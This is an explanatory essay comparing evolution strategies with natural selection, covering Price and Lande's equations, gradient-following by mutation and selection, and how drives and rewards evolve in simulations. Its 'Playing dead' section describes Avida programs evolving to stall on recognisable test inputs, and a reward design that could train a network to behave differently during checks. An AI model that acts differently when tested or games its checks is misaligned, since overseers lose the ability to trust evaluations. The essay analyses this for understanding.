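The strongest historical argument for natural selection is that ES grew out of methods that look more like breeding. After the Berlin group's first experiments, researchers added recombination, by analogy with sex. In one common version, the program averages the parameters of the best-scoring offspring and draws the whole next generation around that average. OpenAI's update goes only a little further and gives every offspring a weight instead of choosing the best ones. That small change matters for Lewontin's conditions, because in the older method offspring still differed in reproduction, since some became parents and others didn't.

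There is a mathematical argument too. The negative weights come from normalisation and aren't needed for the gradient estimate. Suppose that all the raw rewards are positive and that the learning rate happens to equal σ² divided by the batch's average reward. Writing xᵢ for the parameters of offspring number i, the update then simplifies to

θ_new = (F₁x₁ + F₂x₂ + … + F_Nx_N) / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N).

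This is exactly the average that the population would have if each offspring had copied itself in proportion to its reward. So an ES update can move the average just as a round of reproduction would.

ES differs from reproduction because it keeps only the population's average, not the population itself. On Lehman and colleagues' Donut landscape, the ES parent settled in the zero-reward hole at the centre. If its offspring had been able to reproduce, the population would have concentrated in the high-reward area around the hole. Few of its members would have been in the hole, even if their average was still in the middle of it.

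Natural evolution strategies, the family from which OpenAI's method descends, treat the distribution as what evolves. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that ES optimises a whole population and isn't simply a finite-difference method.

Lewontin points out that his principles still apply if we replace "individual" with "population" throughout. They then describe how one population can increase its share of a species. But this requires several populations that differ and reproduce at different rates. ES has only one cloud of offspring, so it optimises a population without meeting this requirement.

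Zhang and colleagues like the name "evolution strategy" partly because it connects the method to decades of earlier research. They write that whether ES is "truly evolution in the spirit of nature" probably matters less for machine learning than what it does and how. That is reasonable for engineers choosing a training method. In the debate about whether human culture evolves, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* similarly observes that we can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include the case we are interested in, so the question is whether doing so is useful. A broad definition is less useful when people infer from the name that trained networks have been through something like a struggle to survive.

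### Five training methods compared

Some other training methods do have reproduction. One example in the table is population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It trains many networks side by side, usually by gradient descent. From time to time, the program replaces the weights and training settings of a network that is doing badly with copies from one that is doing better, then changes the copied settings slightly.

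| Method | Do individuals survive? | Do they inherit? | Do they compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechenberg's original strategy | Yes: the offspring if it is no worse, otherwise the parent | Yes: each offspring is a slightly changed copy of the last winner | Yes: parent against offspring |
| Genetic algorithm (Such and colleagues) | The best network survives unchanged, and other top scorers live on through copies | Yes: each new network is a changed copy of one top scorer | Yes: for places among the parents |
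| Population-based training | Yes: until a better network's copy replaces them | Yes: weights and settings from a better network | Yes: for places in the population |
| OpenAI's ES | No: the program discards every offspring | From the parent, but they pass on no copies | Only for influence on one update |
| SGD | There is one network, which changes | Nothing is copied | No |

Rechenberg's strategy barely meets Lewontin's conditions. The better of the two settings produces another offspring, while the other produces no more. With only two individuals at a time, selection has very little variation to act on.

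The genetic algorithm is a much clearer case. The program by Such and colleagues can store a network as a record of its ancestry, which lists one random seed for the starting network and one for each mutation since. According to Stanley and Clune, this reduces a network with millions of parameters to a few thousand bytes. A similar record for an ES parent would need the seeds and rewards of all the offspring at every update, because all of them contributed to the update.

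The same team's experiments also suggest that reproduction improves on selection alone. Random search generates unrelated networks and keeps the best, which is selection without inheritance. On some Atari games it beat ES and two standard reinforcement-learning methods, but it never beat the genetic algorithm. On the game Frostbite, one network from the genetic algorithm scored 10,500, while ES and the two reinforcement-learning methods scored under 1,000. Natural selection in this sense can be a good way to train a network, but these results aren't evidence for ES.

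In population-based training, a network passes on weights it learned by gradient descent, whereas most organisms can't pass on what they learn. The method can still meet the conditions for natural selection, since Lewontin leaves the mechanism of inheritance open and Godfrey-Smith allows variation that isn't random.

In all these methods a program does the copying, so one might still object that no network really reproduces itself. Godfrey-Smith has some sympathy with this objection. He calls viruses and genes "scaffolded" reproducers because a cell's machinery copies them, and he considers them less clear cases for that reason. The biologist David Queller disagrees in the exchange with Dennett and colleagues, pointing out that cowbirds rely on other species to raise their young and still evolve perfectly well. On either view, the objection applies equally to ES and the genetic algorithm,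 which differ in what happens to an offspring after it has been scored.

### Trial and error with a central record

The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a broader category that fits ES better, which includes any system where variants arise and the successful ones become more common or more likely to be kept. In some of these systems successful variants spread by reproducing, while in others a central mechanism keeps track of what worked. For example, when an animal learns by trial and error, its brain registers the good result of an action and makes similar actions more likely later, without the action itself reproducing.

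ES works in the second way, with the training program as the central mechanism. Godfrey-Smith asks three questions about how Darwinian a process is, and ES looks Darwinian on two of them. Its new variation is undirected, because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. Small improvements can also accumulate, because each batch starts from where the last update ended, though the same is true of SGD, which generates no variants to choose between. But successful variants in ES don't spread by reproducing.

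Godfrey-Smith draws a similar contrast between societies in his summary of a 2014 meeting, *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*. He considers a culture more Darwinian when it is less centralised. A highly centralised society can still change by trial and error, but it resembles a single learner more than an evolving population.

Adding reproduction to ES would be easy. Stanley and Clune describe experiments that used ES to train several agents at once and rewarded them for behaving differently from one another. If a program also copied the more successful agents and dropped the others, the agents would be a Darwinian population, because they would vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates. Each agent would still learn by ordinary ES between rounds of copying.

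## Can natural selection itself be described as following a gradient?

Biologists have described natural selection as climbing a landscape since the early 1930s, when Sewall Wright proposed one whose height is the average fitness of a population. So showing that ES estimates a gradient doesn't settle whether it is a kind of selection. Two equations from the 1970s make Wright's picture precise, and the second uses the same piece of calculus as the ES update.

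### Selection as a covariance

In a short note in *Nature*, Price (1970) worked out how much selection changes the average of anything we can measure in a population. Write z for an individual's trait, such as its height, and W for its number of offspring. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(W, z)/W̄ + a term for imperfect inheritance.

Here W̄ is the average number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(W, z), is the average of the product Wz minus the product of the averages of W and z. It is positive when individuals with a larger z tend to leave more offspring.

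For example, suppose four animals have trait values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. The covariance is 0.75 and the average number of offspring is 1, so the average trait should rise by 0.75 if offspring copy their parents exactly. The offspring's values would then be 2, 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.25, or 0.75 more than the parents' average of 2.5. If every offspring were instead 0.1 smaller than its parent, the second term would be −0.1 and the rise would be 0.65.

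The formula doesn't require genes. Price's example is a university course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. The covariance gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start the course and those who finish it.

A covariance is also a variance multiplied by a slope. If we plot each individual's number of offspring against its trait value and fit a straight line, the change due to selection is exactly proportional to the line's slope, even if the line fits the points badly. Price recommended imagining this plot whenever someone proposes an evolutionary explanation, for instance of why deer shed their antlers every year, because the explanation is probably wrong if the line would be flat.

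The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't explain why some individuals leave more offspring than others. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, stresses that it only divides change into parts. To describe a population as following a gradient, we also need an assumption about how the trait varies.

### Lande's gradient

In *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, Lande (1976) assumed that the trait is normally distributed with mean z̄ and variance V.

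1. Write the average fitness as an integral, W̄ = ∫ W(z) p(z) dz, where p is the bell curve.
2. Differentiate with respect to z̄. The fitness of an individual with a given trait stays the same, and only the number of such individuals changes. Differentiating the bell curve multiplies it by (z − z̄)/V, so the slope of W̄ is Cov(W, z)/V.
3. Divide by W̄. The slope of ln W̄ is then Cov(W, z)/(V·W̄), which is Price's selection term divided by V.

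Selection therefore shifts the average by V times the slope of log average fitness. Offspring inherit only part of this shift, because some of the variation comes from diet, luck and other things that parents don't pass on. If G is the heritable part of the variance, then

change in z̄ = G × (slope of ln W̄ with respect to z̄).

In 1979 Lande extended this to many traits at once. The slope becomes a gradient, and G becomes a matrix that records how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits vary together:

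Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄.

Step 2 also produced the ES update, where differentiating the noise density multiplied it by (x − θ)/σ². If we replace the trait with an offspring's parameters and V with σ², the same algebra gives σ²∇J = Cov(f, x). The two methods correspond as follows.

| Lande's population | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|
| Average trait, z̄ | Parent, θ |
| Variance of the trait | σ², the same for every parameter |
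| Individual fitness, W | Reward of one offspring, f |
| Average fitness, W̄ | Smoothed objective, J |
| Shift per generation, G∇ln W̄ | Update, α∇J on average |

If the rewards are positive and the learning rate α is σ²/J, the two shifts are identical. In the previous section, this learning rate made the ES update equal to a reward-weighted average of the offspring. With any other learning rate, the average update still points in the same direction but has a different length.

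The fitness landscape in Lande's equation is also smoothed, because W̄ averages fitness over the whole population. If the population is spread widely enough, mean fitness can therefore be higher around a low, broad peak than around a tall, narrow one, as in the two-peak example.

### A worked generation

Suppose a trait has a variance of 4, all of it heritable, and an individual with trait value z has fitness exp(0.05z). *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models* (Morrissey and Goudie, 2022) shows that when fitness is exp(a + bz), the selection gradient is b. The gradient here is 0.05, so the average trait value rises by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per generation.

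We can check this without Lande's equation. Multiplying a bell curve with variance 4 by exp(0.05z) gives another bell curve with the same variance and a mean 0.2 higher. Average fitness is exp(0.05z̄ + 0.005), so it rises by about 1% per generation. If only half the variance were heritable, the mean would rise by only 0.1.

An ES run with σ = 2 and a reward of exp(0.05x) also moves by 0.2 on average if its learning rate is 4/J. With a fixed learning rate and raw rewards, its steps would grow with the reward, because it would follow the slope of J rather than the slope of ln J.

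With two traits, the response to selection also depends on the covariance in the matrix G. Suppose each trait has a heritable variance of 4, and the covariance between them is 2. If selection acts only on the first trait, with a gradient of 0.05, the first rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, even though the second doesn't affect fitness. ES doesn't have this side effect on average, because it draws the noise for each parameter independently. A population also can't move in a direction in which it has no heritable variation, however steep the slope.

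Some evolution strategies do have a matrix like G. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation) adjusts the spread of its offspring during the run, widening it in directions where the reward is nearly straight and narrowing it where the reward curves sharply. Frank compares this to Newton's method, which optimises by taking longer steps in directions with less curvature. CMA-ES, Newton's method and Lande's equation all use a matrix to rescale a slope.

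Frank also fits most learning algorithms into one formula, which combines a slope, a matrix that rescales it, a bias term for things like momentum, and noise. Natural selection and ES both fit, but so do SGD and Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks. Fitting the formula is therefore not enough to make ES a kind of natural selection, because the same would then be true of SGD.

### Where the likeness ends

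Lande's equation describes a climb only if an individual's fitness depends on just its own trait. Often fitness also depends on others' traits. Lande's example is a trait that decides rank in a dominance hierarchy, where being large helps only if rivals are smaller.

Suppose fitness in the worked example is instead exp(0.05(z − z̄)), so that individuals benefit only from exceeding the average. Larger individuals still leave more offspring, and the average trait still rises by 0.2 per generation. But average fitness stays at about 1.005, because everyone's rivals grow too. If a small penalty for size is added, making fitness exp(0.05(z − z̄) − 0.01z), selection raises the average trait by 0.16 per generation and thereby lowers average fitness by about 0.16% each time. Lande thought that evolution of this kind must be fairly common and might contribute to some extinctions.

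In ordinary ES this can't happen, because the program scores each offspring on its own. Ranking the rewards does make an offspring's weight depend on how the others scored, much as in a breeding scheme that always removes the worst fifth of a herd. The rewards themselves don't change, though, so the parent can still improve. But when networks are trained by playing against each other, a strategy can spread because it beats the current opponents and leave all the networks worse off.

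Chance also moves a population, through random genetic drift. If 100 individuals picked at random become the parents of the next generation, the average of a trait with variance 4 typically shifts by √(4/100) = 0.2, as much as selection moved it in the worked example. Over 100 generations, selection would move the average by 20 and drift by only about 2, because drift keeps changing direction. But drift could easily hide the effect of weaker selection. Lande found that drift alone could plausibly account for rates of change in the fossil record, even in very large populations.

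Price's formula includes drift only after everyone's offspring can be counted. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* instead treats each individual's number of offspring as random, which adds a term for any link between how many offspring the individual happens to have and what those offspring are like.

The random part of each ES update is a counterpart to drift, and it also shrinks as 1/√N. In fine-tuned language models, it accounts for nearly all the distance the weights move. However, drift in a real population can also eliminate variants permanently. This can't happen in ES, which draws new noise for every update and doesn't carry variants from one update to the next.

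Environments also change, so although Lande's population moves uphill on the current landscape in each generation, the peak may have moved by the next. If the selection gradient in the worked example alternated between 0.05 and −0.05, the average trait would go up and down by 0.2 indefinitely. The landscape also changes slightly at every step of SGD, because each batch of data is different, but those landscapes average out to a fixed one that the designer chose. The same is true of ES when its random levels or questions come from a fixed set. Nature has no fixed set of conditions to sample from, although fluctuations that follow a steady pattern can still favour whatever grows fastest in the long run.

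Selection tends to use up the variation it acts on. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* describes the extreme case, in which there is no mutation and the fittest type eventually makes up the whole population. The increase in average fitness equals the variance in fitness, so progress slows as the population becomes more uniform.

Suppose individual fitness is a bell curve over a trait, with variance 4 and a peak 10 units from the population's average. The trait also starts with a variance of 4, and offspring copy their parents exactly. The table compares this population with one whose variance returns to 4 after every generation, as happens in ES when it redraws its noise.

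| Generation | Distance to the peak, variance used up | Distance to the peak, variance restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

In the first population, the variance falls from 4 to 0.4 by the ninth generation. Mutation would restore some of it, but Frank notes that this can take a while after strong selection. The variance stayed constant in the worked example because exponential fitness shifts a bell curve without narrowing it.

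Lande assumed a constant variance partly because fossils often show roughly constant variability when measured on a suitable scale, but the assumption has limits. *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* traces the prediction of constant genetic variance to the assumption that the effects of the gene variants at each location are never skewed.

### Selection with small mutations

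Lande's equation describes the average of a population, but a single lineage can also follow a gradient. Whitelam and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2021) proved this for small mutations under the rule that a mutated network is kept only if it is no worse. They also covered a rule that sometimes accepts a worse network, with a probability that falls as the network gets worse. Under this second rule, the average step is proportional to the slope, as in ordinary gradient descent.

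When the strict rule was used to train a network with 90 parameters to learn a sine wave, individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the weights averaged over 100 runs were almost the same as those of the network trained by gradient descent. With larger mutations, mutation and selection could still train a network, but they no longer followed the path of gradient descent.

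Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extends the proof to a parent with several offspring. The best offspring replaces the parent unless all of them are worse. When mutations are tiny, only the part of a mutation that lies along the gradient affects an offspring's score, so the best offspring is the one that moved furthest downhill. The parts at right angles to the gradient add random noise to the path. The lineage therefore follows the gradient on average, although the program only ranks the offspring and never averages them.

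Each additional offspring adds less progress than the last. Average progress per generation is about 0.4σ with one offspring and about 2σ with 30, so 30 times as many evaluations produce about five times the progress. If a computer can score only one network at a time, one offspring per generation is most efficient.

People have often assumed that such a search can't work with millions of parameters, because the random sideways movement should undo its progress. Whitelam estimates how much slower it is than gradient descent in the one-offspring case:

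slowdown ≈ 2π × (sum of all curvatures) / (largest curvature).

The curvatures are those of the loss along its principal directions. If they are all equal, the ratio is simply the number of parameters. In real networks, a few directions curve sharply and most hardly curve at all. Measurements suggest that the k-th largest curvature is roughly proportional to 1/kᵃ, with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. Putting this into the formula gives very different slowdowns:

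| Pattern of curvature | One million parameters | One billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equal | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| a = 0.8 | about 470 | about 2,000 |
| a = 1 | about 90 | about 130 |
| a = 1.3 | about 24 | about 25 |

The formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss with fixed curvature, and Whitelam calls it a plausible scaling argument for real networks, not a proof. The slowdown scaled as predicted in the simulations, which used simple bowl-shaped functions with up to five orders of magnitude between the smallest and largest. Liang and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why ES can fine-tune a large language model with 30 offspring. This explanation seems to apply whether a program averages its offspring or selects one of them.

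The one-parent programs meet Lewontin's conditions, though only barely, and they also follow a gradient on average, so following a gradient is not evidence against selection. Any argument that ES is not natural selection must instead be based on what happens to its offspring.

### Is selection equivalent to SGD?

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, makes the stronger claim that natural selection is mathematically equivalent to a form of SGD under simplifying assumptions. In the simplest version, a parent splits into two offspring with tiny random mutations, and one of them, more likely the fitter one, becomes the next parent. Sourbut assumes that the genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers, mutations are equally likely in every direction, genes never mix between lineages, and the fitness function stays the same.

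The result takes one short calculation. Suppose the chance that offspring A wins is ½ + k(f_A − f_B) when the two differ only slightly in fitness. If k were zero, the mutations would cancel out on average and the lineage would go nowhere. With k above zero, the winner tends to be the one whose mutation pointed uphill, and the average step comes to

2kσ²∇f.

This is a gradient step with a learning rate of 2kσ². Sourbut also sketches a version with a large population whose members exchange genes freely. Each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or disappears, and helpful ones are more likely to spread, so the population again moves uphill on average.

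Critics accepted that the average step points along the gradient but rejected the word "equivalent". One objection was that the noise differs. SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples, so it is concentrated in directions where the examples' gradients differ. Mutations are equally large in all directions, including those that don't affect the loss on any example. The balance between noise and progress also differs. In the calculation above, halving σ quarters the useful part of a step but only halves the random part, so with tiny mutations a single step is almost all noise.

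Another objection was that the learning rate in such a model depends on the steepness of the slope, whereas in SGD it doesn't. This objection holds under strict selection, where the fitter offspring always wins. The lineage then moves about 0.56σ uphill per generation however steep the slope, so the learning rate falls as the slope gets steeper. The objection doesn't hold under the gentler rule, because the learning rate is constant in the limit of small mutations.

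The critics also pointed out that when mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, any method that favours better scores will follow the gradient on average, because nothing else distinguishes one direction from another. By that standard, nearly every optimiser that compares nearby points is "equivalent" to gradient descent. A large population without mixing might also split into branches where the landscape slopes away on two sides, and end up resembling many separate runs of gradient descent.

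Sourbut replied that these differences are minor for the purpose of the argument. Practical training methods such as Adam also change the step size and even the direction, yet people still group them with SGD. Sourbut conceded that the argument hadn't matched the distribution of the noise, and listed features of real evolution that the models leave out, including the formation of new species and fitness that depends on the rest of the population. On this account, the argument establishes that selection belongs to a broad class of noisy gradient methods.

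That claim is correct, but as the critics say, it is weaker than equivalence. The difference matters in practice because the average direction of the steps is not enough to predict how good the trained network will be. In the digit experiments of Zhang and colleagues, adding ES-sized noise to an exact gradient nearly doubled the network's mistakes.

### Survival of the flattest

With larger mutations, selection stops following the slope of individual fitness and starts to favour individuals whose mutated descendants also do well. Wilke, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001), using short computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for space.

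They started with 40 different ancestors and let each evolve in two separate populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster copier won at low rates, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won once the mutation rate was high enough.

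The slower programs sat on lower but flatter fitness peaks, so mutations did them less harm. This can let a slower program outcompete a faster one when mutations are frequent. Suppose, hypothetically, that program A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as program B, but 80% of mutations ruin A and only 30% ruin B. With an average of 0.5 mutations per copy, the chance of avoiding a ruinous one is e^(−0.4) for A and e^(−0.15) for B. If B's copying rate is 1, the effective rate of reproduction is about 1.00 for A and 0.86 for B, so A outcompetes B. With an average of 2 mutations per copy, the rates are about 0.30 for A and 0.55 for B, so B outcompetes A.

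ES similarly favours parameters whose mutated copies score well on average, and the walking networks that Lehman and colleagues trained with it tolerated noise unusually well. This preference fades as the mutation size σ shrinks, just as the faster copier won when mutations were rare.

But the digital organisms reached the flatter peak in a way that ES can't. Both kinds of program were present from the start of the competitions, each surrounded by its own mutants, and the programs on the flatter peak won by leaving more descendants, however far apart the two peaks were. An ES parent stuck on a narrow peak far from the flatter one has no second population to replace it.

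## How does natural selection produce drives, and does an evolution strategy share that process?

A drive is a lasting disposition to seek a kind of outcome, such as food or safety, across many situations. Natural selection could produce drives in three ways. First, it favours whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce, and seeking food or avoiding danger helps almost anywhere. Second, it acts on lineages, which can adapt to the process that selects among them. Third, it can build a reward system, with pleasures and pains that steer what an animal learns during its life. ES doesn't favour survival unless its designer rewards survival, and it has no lineages, but researchers have used it to shape something like a reward system.

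### A bonus for staying upright

In nature, nobody defines fitness; it emerges from which replicators survive and reproduce, according to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, contrast this with the more common way of running evolution on a computer, in which a researcher writes a fitness function and the program breeds from whatever scores well. They compare that method to horse breeding.

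ES resembles breeding, because the designer writes the reward and an offspring can't last longer or leave more copies by doing well. If a network trained with ES avoids something that looks like death, the explanation must be in the reward.

The simulated humanoid is a good example, because it learns not to fall. According to Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the documentation for the current version of the benchmark, each time step earns

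reward = 5 + 1.25 × forward speed − small penalties for effort and hard contact.

The 5 points are a bonus for being "healthy", meaning the torso's height is between 1.0 and 2.0. By default, the episode ends when the torso leaves that range or after 1,000 steps (15 simulated seconds). *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) gives the same bonus and height limits for the version in use when OpenAI published its ES results.

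Most of a good score therefore comes from not falling. The table compares three imaginary humanoids, ignoring the penalties, and shows what would happen if the designer changed the bonus from +5 to −5.

| Behaviour | Steps | Total with a bonus of +5 | Total with a bonus of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| Walks at 0.8 metres per second | 1,000 | 6,000 | −4,000 |
| Lunges at 4 metres per second and falls | 50 | 500 | 0 |

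The bonus makes up 5,000 of the 6,000 points that count as a competent walk. With the sign reversed, the humanoid that falls over after less than a second scores best of the three. ES would optimize either reward in the same way.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained walkers with augmented random search, the close relative of ES that Lange and Sprekeler later used. The bonus was large enough that some of the networks learned to stand still for all 1,000 steps, so the researchers subtracted it during training.

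Gradient-based training responds to the bonus in much the same way. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes a two-legged walker trained with TD3, a reinforcement-learning method that uses backpropagation. The walker tended to fall forwards with no bonus and to stand still with a bonus of 5. It walked best with a bonus of 1.

A network that has learned not to fall doesn't necessarily have a drive to survive. It converts joint positions and speeds into forces on the joints. Falling was the only threat in its training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to avoid others.

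Evolution strategies can also train a network to make its player die repeatedly. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolution strategy, different from OpenAI's, on the Atari game Q*bert. In one solution that Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The player earns points for killing the enemy and, because of a bug in the game, doesn't lose a life when it dies. The network repeats this until the game reaches its limit of 100,000 frames.

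Organisms also die when dying leaves more descendants, as Pacific salmon do soon after spawning. But survival usually helps an organism reproduce, whereas it helps an ES offspring only if it raises the reward. Staying in operation may be useful for many goals, but that is a separate argument about drives and applies to any training method.

A designer could also reward survival directly. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes one reward for longevity and another for replication. It predicts that agents rewarded for longevity will eventually discover replication too, because no individual lives forever. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* similarly proposes a reward that would let ordinary reinforcement learning maximise evolutionary fitness. With such rewards, we should expect gradient-based training to favour survival as well,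 because the pressure comes from the objective, which is not specific to evolutionary algorithms.

### Sixty thousand agents without a reward

Some simulations do leave fitness undefined. The largest of these, described in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), has populations of more than 60,000 agents living and reproducing on a grid of about a million cells. Each agent has its own small neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. An agent dies if it runs short of water, energy or biomass (the material its body is made of), gets killed or grows too old. If it has collected enough of these resources, it can choose to reproduce.

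A child gets a copy of its parent's weights with Gaussian noise added, just as in ES. But this child stays in the world and can have children of its own. There is no reward, and agents don't learn during their lives.

In one set of experiments, the agents lived on a beach beside an ocean. In a typical run without a compass, agents in the water sometimes wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died there. Biomass from their bodies built up on the beach, where the others couldn't use it. The population shrank, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

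Agents with a compass started out the same way, but after about 150,000 steps some began to travel inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population remained largely stable until the run ended at 2 million steps. This behaviour emerged in all four runs at each of the three largest map sizes, but less reliably on smaller maps.

Bejjani and colleagues also let agents attack one another and eat the resources a victim left on the ground. Agents that could see their surroundings attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75% of their attacks killed another agent. The team interprets this as a sign of specialised predation. Blind agents on large maps sometimes had high kill rates too, which makes the comparison less clear. In some cases this was because agents crowded together, so an attack was likely to hit another agent.

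This is fairly good evidence that reproduction and death are enough to produce resource-seeking, and perhaps killing, without anyone rewarding either. It is less clear whether these behaviours are drives. The networks have no memory, so each action depends only on what the agent currently senses, and a simple rule such as "head west when low on water" might explain much of the beach behaviour. The designers also made the world, including the rule that a dead agent's resources remain available. Selection also didn't stop many of the populations from dying out.

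### Playing dead

Lineages can adapt to a test, just as they can to food and water. The clearest example is Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves and compete. A program's fitness is essentially how fast it copies itself. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) calls Avida an instance of Darwinian evolution, not just a simulation of it, because the programs actually vary, inherit and reproduce at different rates.

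Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe how one of them, Charles Ofria, tried to stop this kind of fitness from improving. He wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, without the effect of tasks that let them run faster and so copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

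Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they looked dead in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else. No organism had to understand the test. Mutants that stalled on those inputs stayed in the population, while faster mutants that didn't stall were removed.

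Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but speeds still rose because some organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

Reproduction makes that gamble worthwhile because a one-time risk can bring an advantage that multiplies each generation. Suppose an organism that survives the test has 1.5 times as many descendants per generation as its rivals. After ten generations, its line will have grown about 58 times as much as theirs (1.5¹⁰). Allowing for the 50% risk of deletion, its expected number of descendants is still about 29 times theirs. This calculation ignores later mutations, each of which would trigger another test.

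The fix that finally worked was to track copying speeds along each lineage and delete any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors, so the organisms no longer had a separate test to pass.

This can't happen in ordinary ES, because offspring exist only during the test. One that held back during scoring would gain nothing later, and its low score would only push the parent away from its parameters. To reproduce the Avida case, a designer would have to use the test to remove offspring that copy themselves quickly, and let the rest keep running and copying themselves somewhere without scoring. The result would be an evolving population, and calling it ES would be misleading.

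A weaker version of playing dead needs much less. Suppose the designer's reward is

reward = speed on ordinary inputs − penalty × speed on test inputs.

If a network can tell test inputs from the rest, its best strategy is to be slow on the test inputs and fast on the others. Both ES and SGD could find this strategy. A designer might accidentally create such a reward by rewarding performance throughout training and adding a penalty that applies only during recognisable checks.

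So training a network to behave differently during a test doesn't require lineages. The Avida case is unusual because copying speed kept rising even though the experimenter never rewarded it. The advantage came from the extra copies, which the test didn't control.

### Where rewards come from

An animal can't learn to avoid predators from being eaten. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, give this as the reason prey need an innate fear of predators. Fear is unpleasant and comes while the animal is still alive, so the animal can learn to avoid whatever frightens it.

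This involves two objectives. Fitness measures how well a whole life went, while rewards guide learning from moment to moment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards would lead to the highest fitness, an idea that Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later developed as the optimal reward framework. In symbols, the optimal reward function is

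R* = the R that maximises E[F(life of an agent that learns from R)],

where F is fitness and E averages over the environments the agent might be born into.

The best reward for an agent can differ from its fitness. In a test world called Hungry-Thirsty, food and water are in different places, and an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Fitness depends only on how much time the agent spends without hunger, but a reward that also depends on thirst helps the agent learn sooner that it should drink. An observer might say that the agent has a drive for water, although water contributes nothing directly to its fitness.

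*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) recounts that in these experiments Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through the possible reward functions, rather than evolving them, and found that the best one could differ from fitness. The reward for relieving thirst arises because the outer search scores whole lives, while the inner learner needs more frequent guidance. A different outer search should also find this reward if it searches well enough.

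*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates agents that inherit two numbers, which set how rewarding it is to eat and to move. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and learns from those rewards by reinforcement learning. Agents with more energy live longer and have more children, so selection acts on the two numbers through births and deaths, without an assigned fitness score.

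The rewards started at random values, and a positive reward for food evolved, as expected. The reward for movement became slightly negative, like fatigue, in some cases and strongly positive in others. The positive reward for movement surprised the researchers because it can make agents waste energy.

Their 2025 study added predators and gave prey inherited rewards for seeing a predator or another prey animal. A negative reward for seeing a predator works like fear. Most prey evolved this fear in three of the five main runs, but in the other two, most evolved an attraction to predators. These prey were also strongly attracted to one another, and the researchers suggest that living in groups may have replaced individual escape as a defence.

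In one of the runs, the two strategies coexisted for millions of steps before the more fearful line outnumbered the other. Stronger fear evolved when predators had bigger mouths, which made prey easier to catch.

Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with pits. Falling into one took 10 units of energy from an agent, a serious loss when reproduction requires 20 to 30. Two of the seven populations died out, and agents in the other five evolved to like the sight of pits. Food tended to build up around the pits, probably because agents were less successful at collecting it there, and a productive agent could survive several falls.

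These simulations are small, with only a few runs each, but they suggest that natural selection doesn't always produce a fear of danger. Selection favours whichever rewards lead to more descendants in a particular world, which in this one included a taste for dangerous places.

Rewards can evolve under other rules of survival. In *Habitats* (2026), Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama use language models to write small programs that serve as reward functions. Each reward function trains its own agent by reinforcement learning. A reward function survives if its agent earns more of that reward than any other agent in the population does, and more than random actions would. The language models then write new reward functions, often by modifying survivors.

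The method produced varied behaviours that could be reused. In a simulated card environment, where each agent was a table of learned action values instead of a neural network, the team trained a controller to choose among 15 of the surviving agents on ten new tasks. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller beat agents trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes more often than not, although its 10,000 episodes don't include the training of the 15 agents.

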